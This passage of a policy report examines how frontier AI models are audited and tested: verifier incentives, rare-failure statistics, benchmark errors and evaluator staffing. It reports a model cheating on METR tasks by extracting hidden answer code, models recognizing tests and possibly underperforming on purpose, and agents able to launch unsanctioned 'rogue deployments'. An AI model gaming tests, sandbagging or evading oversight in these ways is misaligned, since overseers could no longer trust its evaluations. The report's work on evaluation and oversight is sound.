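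An overseer would also have trouble finding inspectors who were both qualified and independent. Many would come from the firms they inspected and might hope to return. The overseer could recruit from universities, as Gujarat did for its repeat visits. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors for a similar reason.

Assigning an auditor removes a reason for her to be lenient, but she can still be careless or incompetent, and inspecting her work catches that. If a legislature could afford only one of these reforms at first, assignment with a fixed fee would probably be the better choice, because it would be cheap to set up and an inspector could not easily detect a lenient judgment in a field where experts often disagree.

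### Legal protection for verified developers

Lawmakers who don't want to require audits can reward companies for volunteering. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model if they choose to be certified by an authorized private body. The presumption of reasonable care that California's legislators removed from SB 813 would have offered developers less protection.

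The argument for legal protection is strongest where an audit creates legal risk for the company that orders it. Employers in New York faced this risk when their audit results were bad, and *Null Compliance* notes that no federal agency had offered them a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability on stated conditions. A developer in a similar position might prefer a shallow audit, or none, to one that documented its weaknesses. Supporters can also argue that a specialist verifier is better able than a jury to judge whether a developer was careful.

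But protection from liability shifts the losses from a mistaken certificate onto the people the model injures. It also weakens the developer's reason to do more than the verifier requires, which matters when the verifier's tests are unreliable. Protection would also reduce the number of lawsuits, which can reveal internal documents that no auditor saw.

Legal protection would also make shopping for a lenient verifier more profitable. Suppose Tarn expects to lose $50 million a year to lawsuits and a certificate would halve that. The certificate is then worth $25 million a year, while the audit costs about $1 million. Tarn would have a strong reason to find the IVO most likely to certify it, and that IVO could charge far more than a careful competitor. Legal protection would be much safer if someone other than the developer chose the verifier.

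Where audits are compulsory, as they will be for the largest developers in Illinois, the state doesn't need to offer legal protection to get companies to take part, but it might still want them to look hard for problems. A narrower rule could stop an injured person from using an audit finding as proof of carelessness if the developer had fixed the problem promptly and before the injury. The developer would remain fully liable for anything it ignored. Tarn would then get protection for repairing a weak filter that its auditor had found, but not for simply holding a certificate.

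Auditors also want legal protection, for different reasons. Brundage and colleagues fear that a developer whose share price fell after a critical report could bring an enormous claim against an audit firm that earned modest fees. A firm facing that risk might sensibly refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. They favor a limited safe harbor for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit was supposed to cover. A law that gave broad immunity to both certified developers and the firms that certify them would have that result.

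## How much can a test result prove?

If a model completes an attack on a simulated network, its testers know that it can do so, but they learn much less if it fails or behaves well throughout. The dangerous behavior may be too rare to appear in the test, the model may have needed better tools, or it may have noticed that it was being tested. Researchers spent much of 2025 and 2026 measuring how much these problems matter, and they now have partial remedies for some of them.

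### Why a clean record leaves room for failures

Suppose Tarn Labs runs 1,000 trials of Tarn-4 and sees no dangerous answers. Let p be the chance of a dangerous answer in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

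Tarn's 1,000 clean trials therefore leave room for a failure rate as high as 0.3%. If people use Tarn-4 ten million times a day, as many as 30,000 of its answers could be dangerous. The true number may be zero, but Tarn would need 30 million clean trials to lower that limit to one a day.

Developers and researchers often report zeros of this kind. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that saw no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the real rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900. Average scores can also hide differences in failure rates. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) says that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ roughly tenfold in their expected number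 of failures once many people use them.

### Real trials are neither independent nor representative

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a fresh, random sample of real use. Suppose Tarn's 1,000 trials consist of ten prompts, each repeated 100 times, and that whether Tarn-4 fails depends almost entirely on the prompt. Tarn then has the equivalent of ten trials, and the limit is 26% instead of 0.3%. Attackers also break the assumption, because they search for a prompt that works instead of choosing one at random. If an attacker posts that prompt online, thousands of people can copy it.

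Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They use a small set of queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. A model that refuses a harmful request almost every time may still answer it once in a thousand tries, so they measure that small chance for each query. They then fit a line to the ten most dangerous queries to estimate how the risk grows with the number of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are crude, but a count of zero failures would have given no forecast. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those the model receives in deployment.

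Reichherzer and colleagues instead make the failure common and use the results to estimate how often it occurs in the real model. Developers often train a model further to suppress an unwanted behavior. The researchers compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after that training, then reverse the change and exaggerate it until the behavior is frequent enough to count. They estimate how quickly the rate falls as they remove the exaggeration and extrapolate the trend to the real model.

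Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. About 1,000 labeled runs were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, which could otherwise take hundreds of thousands of runs. But the tester needs both versions of the model and its full word probabilities, and has to know which failure to look for. The researchers used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, so the method may be less accurate on a frontier model.

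*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure the testers have not yet seen. Naturalists have a similar problem when they ask how likely the next animal is to belong to an unrecorded species.

The method uses an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that this chance is still above, say, 10%. If the claim is true, the odds don't favor him, and he has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying his money by 20. If he does, the testers can reject the claim and stop. The 5% limit holds whenever they stop, so Tarn could check the result every evening. With an ordinary error bar, checking every evening and stopping when the result looks good would make the model seem safer than it is.

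On a collection of real coding sessions, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure had fallen below 10%. Using an AI judge for most of the labeling cut the number of verified labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. A 10% chance would be far too high if the unknown failures were dangerous, and the method treats harmless and disastrous new failures the same. It also requires sessions drawn from real use, or from a source that differs from real use in a known way.

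OpenAI has come closest to testing on real use, by replaying past conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. The company removes the old model's answer from a recent conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and counts the bad answers. It registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before releasing GPT-5.4 and retrospectively made similar predictions for earlier models. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about ten times larger. According to The Decoder, the simulation was right 92% of the time about whether misbehavior would become more or less common.

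OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, such behavior could still occur up to 50 times daily. Old conversations may also be a poor guide to what people will do with a much more capable model, and a sample of them is unlikely to include one with a would-be bioterrorist.

Outside testers usually can't read private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. That is accurate enough for an outsider to notice if a developer's own estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

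### A low score is only a lower bound

A model may be able to do more than a low capability score shows. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on UK AISI's longest cyber tasks when it had no token limit.

The conclusion of a test can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose Tarn-4 has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each try. A tester who runs it once will probably see a failure, but an attacker who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. If the attacker can tell when the attack has worked, he loses only the money he spent on the failed attempts.

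After a model's release, users keep getting more out of it by writing better tools and sharing prompts that work. A score from launch week can therefore come to understate what the model can do, even if the model never changes.

The best available remedy is to test at several budgets and publish all the scores. If Tarn-4's score stops rising between 10 million and 100 million tokens, a larger budget probably won't raise it much, although a new technique might. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the testers should say so, as UK AISI did with its ranges. A developer can also set its threshold for adding safeguards well below the level it fears, to leave a margin for abilities the testers missed. But nobody can measure in advance how much a more skilled tester would have found, so the size of that margin is partly a guess.

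Treating a test score as a lower bound on a model's ability also assumes that the model actually solved the tasks it passed. The score can overstate the model's ability if the model got the answers by cheating or if the scoring program is too lenient.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, questions about pathogens have low validity as a test of the ability to make biological weapons if they measure only general knowledge of microbiology.

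For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. Definitions of "harmlessness", for example, are contested because people disagree about what counts as harm. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

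The sample covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, so these percentages may not apply to the tests that UK AISI or SecureBio run, but the specific faults are still worth checking for. For example, Bean and colleagues point out that a mathematics exam written for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not show that a model can handle harder numbers.

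Error bars are the easiest improvement to make. For Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. For the later version's 6 in 10, it runs from 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that the later version's better record on The Last Ones could be luck. Error bars account only for chance variation, however, so they don't show whether a test is relevant, no matter how many times it is run.

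Testers can check a test's relevance by comparing its scores with those of other tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a valid measure's scores should agree with other tests of the same ability and agree less with tests of different abilities. If Tarn-4's virology score merely followed its scores in law and history, the virology test would probably be measuring general knowledge. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist of eight recommendations but did not measure how much following it improves a test's predictions.

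### Errors in the tests themselves

Even a test that measures the right ability can have errors in its answer key. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

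Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised all the models' scores but left their ranking similar. Presumably the old answer key had marked some correct answers wrong. The old scores were therefore better for comparing models than for judging how good any of them was.

Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The company later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so the unflagged tasks may contain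 more errors.

The faults can raise or lower a score. Some tests reject working programs for not matching details missing from the instructions, while others accept incomplete programs. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would have scored 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

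Errors like these matter most near a threshold. Suppose Tarn promises extra safeguards if a model scores above 75% on a set of 100 biology questions, and 30 of the questions have wrong answers in the key. A model that knew every correct answer would score 70%, so Tarn would not have to add the safeguards. Tests of dangerous abilities are often secret, for good reason, so fewer outsiders can find the mistakes.

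One remedy is to audit the questions, which led to corrections across two-fifths of FrontierMath. OpenAI notes that better models can now inspect tasks in a depth that used to be impractical. A regulator could require such an audit before a company relies on a test to show that it needs no further safeguards.

### One model, three answers

METR measures how capable AI agents are by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

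In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
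| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Removing the cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If a model succeeds on nearly all the remaining tasks, its 50% point lies beyond the hardest of them, and a few results can change the estimate greatly. For comparison, METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

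Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to learn whether the model can do the work, because a real research project has no hidden answer to steal. But this can understate the model's ability, since it may cheat on a task it could have done properly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. A regulator would learn more from that score about the model's skill at finding loopholes than about its engineering skill.

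METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was unlikely to enable fully automated AI research, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. The standard result's error bar, 5 to 40 hours, excludes both other estimates because it accounts for chance but not for the choice of scoring rule.

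Publishing all three results was useful because a single figure of 11.3 hours would have looked much more certain than it was. To make the measurement more precise, METR still needs longer tasks and test environments that are harder to cheat in. Longer tasks take time to build and may not stay useful for long, as UK AISI found with its Zero Energy range.

### What the biology trial left open

Written biology tests do not show how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus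 from its genetic sequence.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the data were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

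Hong and colleagues learned more from partial progress. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The researchers also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely for those people using those models.

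A skilled attacker might get more help from the same models. Participants struggled to get accurate help with the DNA work, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial also ended in August 2025, and models have improved since. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would.

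The result is still useful against exaggerated claims. UK AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol, but the trial gives reason to doubt that AI helps them just as much to carry one out. A regulator still could not use the trial to declare any current model safe.

### Models that recognize tests

A model might behave well because it has noticed signs that it is being tested, such as a company that seems made up or a temptation that is too convenient, just as a driver slows down when he spots a police car. It could also underperform on purpose to avoid restrictions. In either case, the results would make the model seem safer than it would be in public use.

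Models can recognize many tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort real conversations from tests, it labeled traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. Sol reasoned about its environment and still cheated openly, which METR found partly reassuring. If OpenAI could detect and report such obvious misbehavior, it would probably also notice a more serious tendency, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection instead of to behave. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot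 show whether a model has improved or learned to avoid detection. To find out, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Replaying real conversations is the best current way to keep models from recognizing a test. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabeled as tests. OpenAI also found similar rates for simulated and real conversations when it searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about tests or oversight.

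Agents are harder to simulate because they use files, websites and other programs that change. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of those tools, using records of 120,000 tasks that agents had done for its staff. At first, a judge comparing a simulated task with a real one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had better information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

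But ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to do something catastrophic. To see what Tarn-4 would do if it could copy its own weights, testers have to invent the opportunity, and the model can more easily recognize an invented opportunity as a test. The method also relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, so it would miss a motive the model did not write down.

### What regulators can use today's tests for

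| Regulatory use | Support from present tests | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability | Strong | Testers confirm how the model succeeded |
| Ordering a fix for a specific weakness | Strong | Testers repeat the attack, and variations on it, after the fix |
| Comparing a new model with an older one | Moderate | Same tasks, budget and scoring, and tasks hard enough to separate the models |
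| Tracking common misbehavior | Moderate, down to about 1 in 200,000 messages | Recent conversations, and a check against real use after release |
| Certifying that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Weak | Thorough elicitation and a score far below the threshold |
| Certifying that a catastrophe is very unlikely | Almost none | Evidence from outside the test |

Regulators can make thresholds more reliable by accounting for error bars. Suppose Tarn must add safeguards if Tarn-4 can answer at least half of a large set of dangerous questions. Tarn-4 scores 45% on a sample of 100, with a margin of error of about 10 points. A regulator could exempt Tarn only if the whole interval were below 50%. Since the interval runs from about 35% to 55%, Tarn would have to add the safeguards or test more. If Tarn-4 still scored 45% on 1,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about 3 points and Tarn would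 be exempt. Under this rule, testing on too few questions would count against the developer. The rule would not correct for weak elicitation or a faulty answer key.

A law could also require each report to state the number of independent trials, the budget, the scoring rule, how the testers handled cheating, and whether the model showed signs of recognizing the test. These disclosures would add little work, because testers need the information anyway. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them fail, and the same rule would suit test results. A low score that depended on a 10-million-token budget should lapse once attackers can easily afford 100 million.

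Today's tests aren't suitable for measuring very small risks, and no amount of disclosure would change that. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that a model had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year. For risks that rare, a regulator has to rely mainly on other evidence, such as who can copy the weights, whether the model can reach the internet, and whether anyone would notice a problem in time to shut the model down.

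## Is there enough capacity for a mandatory regime?

There are probably enough qualified people to audit six large developers a year and test their main releases in moderate depth, but not enough to test every release thoroughly. Most of the technical staff at the two leading government institutes work for Britain, so American regulators cannot count on them.

An assessor needs people, money, computing power, secure premises, legal access to the model, and time. More of one does not always make up for too little of another. For example, an assessment might take twelve people four weeks when the developer wants it done in one. Hiring 48 people would not help if each test run takes two days and depends on the result of the previous run.

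### What governments have

UK AISI has the most resources. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. AISI's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls the institute the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks, which gives an idea of how small the field is. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise its yearly budget by about 60%.

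CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has far less. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* shows that Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, NIST. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. It reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If that ratio holds for technical staff, CAISI has about 30.

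Congress may provide more funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million.

More money would not make CAISI stable or independent. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), some critics fear the White House could alter or mute CAISI's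 findings to please the industry, while others think the move might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they oversee the whole AI Act, and only some work on general-purpose models. That year it also offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with systemic-risk testing.

American state agencies need fewer people because they don't have to test models. California's Government Operations Agency has to write criteria for IVOs and register auditors. New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator. Illinois officials will have to read a handful of long audit reports a year. If two specialists spent four weeks on each of six reports, the work would take 48 person-weeks, or about one full-time job. Illinois could manage with two or three qualified people, if it can recruit them on a state salary. Without them, its checks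 could be as superficial as New York City's checks of hiring audits were.

### What private assessors have

In six months of 2026, METR received commitments of about $71 million, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, the 2024 contributions would pay for 27 evaluators for a year, and the 2026 commitments would pay for about 140 for one year or 47 for three.

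METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The policy protects its independence but excludes some of the wealthiest potential donors who understand its work.

METR studied the internal models of four developers. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the developers' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so someone will have to repeat the study often. It is impressive that one nonprofit covered four of the largest developers, but it also means that much of the world's knowledge of their internal models depends on one group's methods.

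Commercial testing is growing too. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, and Accenture, a much larger firm, has entered the field. Firms like these can expand quickly when customers pay, but their most obvious customers are the developers.

### How much work would a mandate create?

A rough estimate needs four assumptions:

- The law covers six large developers.
- Each releases four major models a year. OpenAI released at least that many in 2026, but some companies release fewer.
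- Each model test takes 48 person-weeks. Three people spend four weeks on each of four subjects: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, unwanted behavior, and safeguards. Four weeks is the minimum that the evaluators' own standard often recommends.
- Each yearly audit takes 100 person-weeks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level would cost at least $1 million, which buys 100 weeks of work at $10,000 a week.

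The yearly total is then:

6 × (4 × 48 + 100) = 1,752 person-weeks

Evaluators also need time to build new tests, because the old ones become too easy. An evaluator who works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them on new tests has 22 weeks left for assessments. The regime would therefore need about 80 evaluators, who would cost about $40 million a year. That is four times CAISI's yearly appropriation but less than half of what Obernolte wants for it.

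The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low | High | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 4 | 12 | 55 to 160 |
| Major releases per developer per year | 2 | 8 | 55 to 130 |
| Person-weeks per model test | 12 | 192 | 40 to 235 |
| Person-weeks per company audit | 30 | 400 | 60 to 160 |

The depth of the model tests matters most. At the low end, three people spend one week on each subject, similar to the four business days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. At the high end, six people spend eight weeks on each subject. That is about half the effort of Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, where six people will spend four months, or about 100 person-weeks, on a single subject.

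CAISI's 30 or so technical staff and the 47 people METR could afford for three years come to about 77, close to the estimated need of 80. Apollo, SecureBio, Transluce and the commercial firms would add more, and UK AISI's staff would more than double the total. But these people already have other work, and many of them do research rather than assessments. If regulators wanted tests at the high end, CAISI, METR and UK AISI together would not have enough staff.

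The yearly average also understates demand in busy periods. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the same month METR tested Claude Opus 5.5. If eight of the year's 24 releases came within two months, testing them would take 384 person-weeks, which would require about 44 evaluators working on nothing else for those two months.

### Where the shortages are

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The highest ordinary federal salaries are just under $200,000, and UK AISI has advertised most of its technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. Frontier developers can pay several times as much, including shares. Kratsios wants talented people to come for "tours of duty". They would bring current knowledge of how developers work, but an official who plans to return to industry in two years may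 not want to offend a future employer.

Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite a warning from CDT researchers that shared social circles and ways of thinking could produce an ideological "monoculture". For example, UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This experience probably helps the institute find faults that outsiders would miss. But if most evaluators trained at the same few companies, they may all overlook the same danger.

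Evaluators recruited from a developer may also own shares in it. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring evaluators from assessing a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. An engineer who left OpenAI for METR and still owned OpenAI shares would have to sell them or not assess OpenAI, the company she knows best. Suppose five people in the country can run a good virology test. If two own shares in Tarn Labs and a third is married to a Tarn employee who does, the rule leaves two people to evaluate Tarn, and both may be busy.

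Even fewer people can test models for nuclear risks. An evaluator needs classified US information to judge whether a model's advice on weapon design is correct, and she normally has to be an American citizen with a security clearance, which can take many months to get. A private firm could check whether a model refuses to give such advice, but it would need government specialists to tell it how dangerous the answers were.

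Computing costs depend on what the testers want to learn. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest cyber range cost $429, so a dozen runs cost about $5,000, less than one evaluator's pay for a week. But a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that it happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and those runs would cost almost $1.3 million. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

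Developers can reduce this cost by giving assessors free credits, as OpenAI did for METR, but the assessors then depend more on the developers. Britain is accepting similar help for its biosecurity work. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits, twice what the government is spending on the lab.

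Studies that need human participants cost even more. The trial of AI help for laboratory beginners would have needed about 600 participants to give a clear answer. If 600 people each worked 20 hours a week for eight weeks at $30 an hour, their pay alone would be about $2.9 million. Nobody could repeat that for each of 24 releases, but testers could run one large study a year and use cheaper tests to judge how much each new model had changed.

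Small organizations also find it hard to protect what developers show them. METR needed help from security consultants to investigate two attacks on its systems this year (METR, 2026). Letting assessors work on a developer's premises avoids some of this risk and saves them the cost of a secure office. But the developer then controls the building and computers, and may be able to see what the assessors are reading.

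More staff and better offices would not get an assessor into a company that refuses to cooperate. Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to listen to CAISI. Auditors in Illinois, by contrast, will have a legal right to the materials they reasonably need.

### Training, accreditation and mixed teams

Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to prove their skill in proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do. The organizers could plant a fault in a small model and check whether an evaluator finds it. They would sometimes slip test cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them, to see whether they are as careful as in an exam. They would certify those who passed and retest them periodically. Neither the criteria nor the institutions for this exist yet.

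The people Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that the profession needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience with risk management, but disagreed on how much of each. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend separate certification tracks. A biologist could qualify to test whether a model helps users with pathogens without learning to audit a board of directors. They also warn that accreditation will not solve every problem.

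Accreditation would not add many evaluators by 2028, and overly strict requirements could exclude some good ones. It would mainly help newcomers. A developer or regulator who cannot judge an evaluator's work will tend to hire someone with a famous former employer, which keeps the pool small. A skills test open to anyone would give a university biologist or a bank's security specialist another way to get hired.

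Accountants could take over part of the audits sooner. If they did 60 of the 100 person-weeks of work in each audit, such as checking records and internal controls, the six audits would need 240 person-weeks from AI specialists instead of 600. The whole regime would need about 63 specialists instead of 80. The reduction is modest because most of the work is in the model tests. Kalkar and colleagues would allow teams of accountants and AI specialists if one organization remained responsible for the result.

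### Sharing tests between countries

If the United States, the EU and Britain each required a full test of all 24 releases, the testing would take 3,456 person-weeks a year. If they accepted one another's results, it would take 1,152. The difference is the work of about 105 evaluators, more than the original estimate for the whole regime. No two governments currently require the same outside tests, so accepting one another's results would mostly prevent future duplication. CAISI and UK AISI already have an agreement to share research and testing.

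A mistake in one test, such as the setup error on UK AISI's hardest range, would affect every country that relied on that test. To catch such mistakes, governments could repeat a random sixth of the tests. That would mean repeating only four tests a year, which would take about nine evaluators.

They would also have to trust one another. European regulators might hesitate to rely on an American institute that takes instructions from the White House and cannot publish its findings. Some results, especially on nuclear weapons, would be too secret to share in full. Mutual recognition seems most practical for cyber tests, where another institute can rerun the same simulated attack.

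### Starting in stages

If regulators wait for enough assessors before requiring assessments, there may never be enough, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, March 2025) argued that the EU should require outside assessments by default, but exempt a developer that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The requirement would give new firms the certainty to enter the market, and the exemption would deal with the shortage in the meantime. The EU's Code later adopted a similar exemption. Soder and Oueslati also proposed competitions and public grants to help new assessors get started, and an accreditation scheme run by the AI Office.

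In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski describe two ways for such a profession to begin. Underwriters Laboratories started in 1894, when an insurance investigator opened a Chicago laboratory to test electrical equipment that was burning down buildings. In that case, the measurements came before the profession. After the crash of 1929, Congress built a profession around audits through the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The second example is closer to Illinois, except that financial auditors already had standard ways to check accounts, and AI auditors still have to develop many of their methods.

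A law can also create demand faster than good auditors can meet it, and cheap, careless auditors may take the work, as some did in Gujarat. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, about 18 months after the act's signing, which is enough time to assemble teams from existing specialists but not to train many new ones.

A regulator with only 40 evaluators could give all six developers the lightest model tests, or test three developers at the full depth of the original estimate. It should probably start with the three developers whose models are most capable. Light tests of all six would look fairer but could produce reassuring but unreliable reports. The regulator should set a date in advance for adding the other three developers, because otherwise they will have a reason to argue that the system isn't ready for them.

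Kalkar and colleagues would also introduce standards in stages. At first, regulators would approve IVOs only for particular kinds of work, based on what regulators can check now, such as expertise and quality control. Regulators would require proven test methods once researchers had developed them.

### Using AI to evaluate AI

AI systems already do some of the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR cautions that the approach will need considerable work as models become more capable.

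In Li and colleagues' study, using an AI judge reduced human labeling by 71% but required many more sessions. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, however, found their AI agents' analysis much less reliable than people's.

If AI could halve the human work in model tests, the regime would need about 53 evaluators instead of 80. That would help more than handing part of the audits to accountants. AI would also let evaluators read far more of a model's output than they could alone, so a regulator might prefer deeper tests to a smaller staff.

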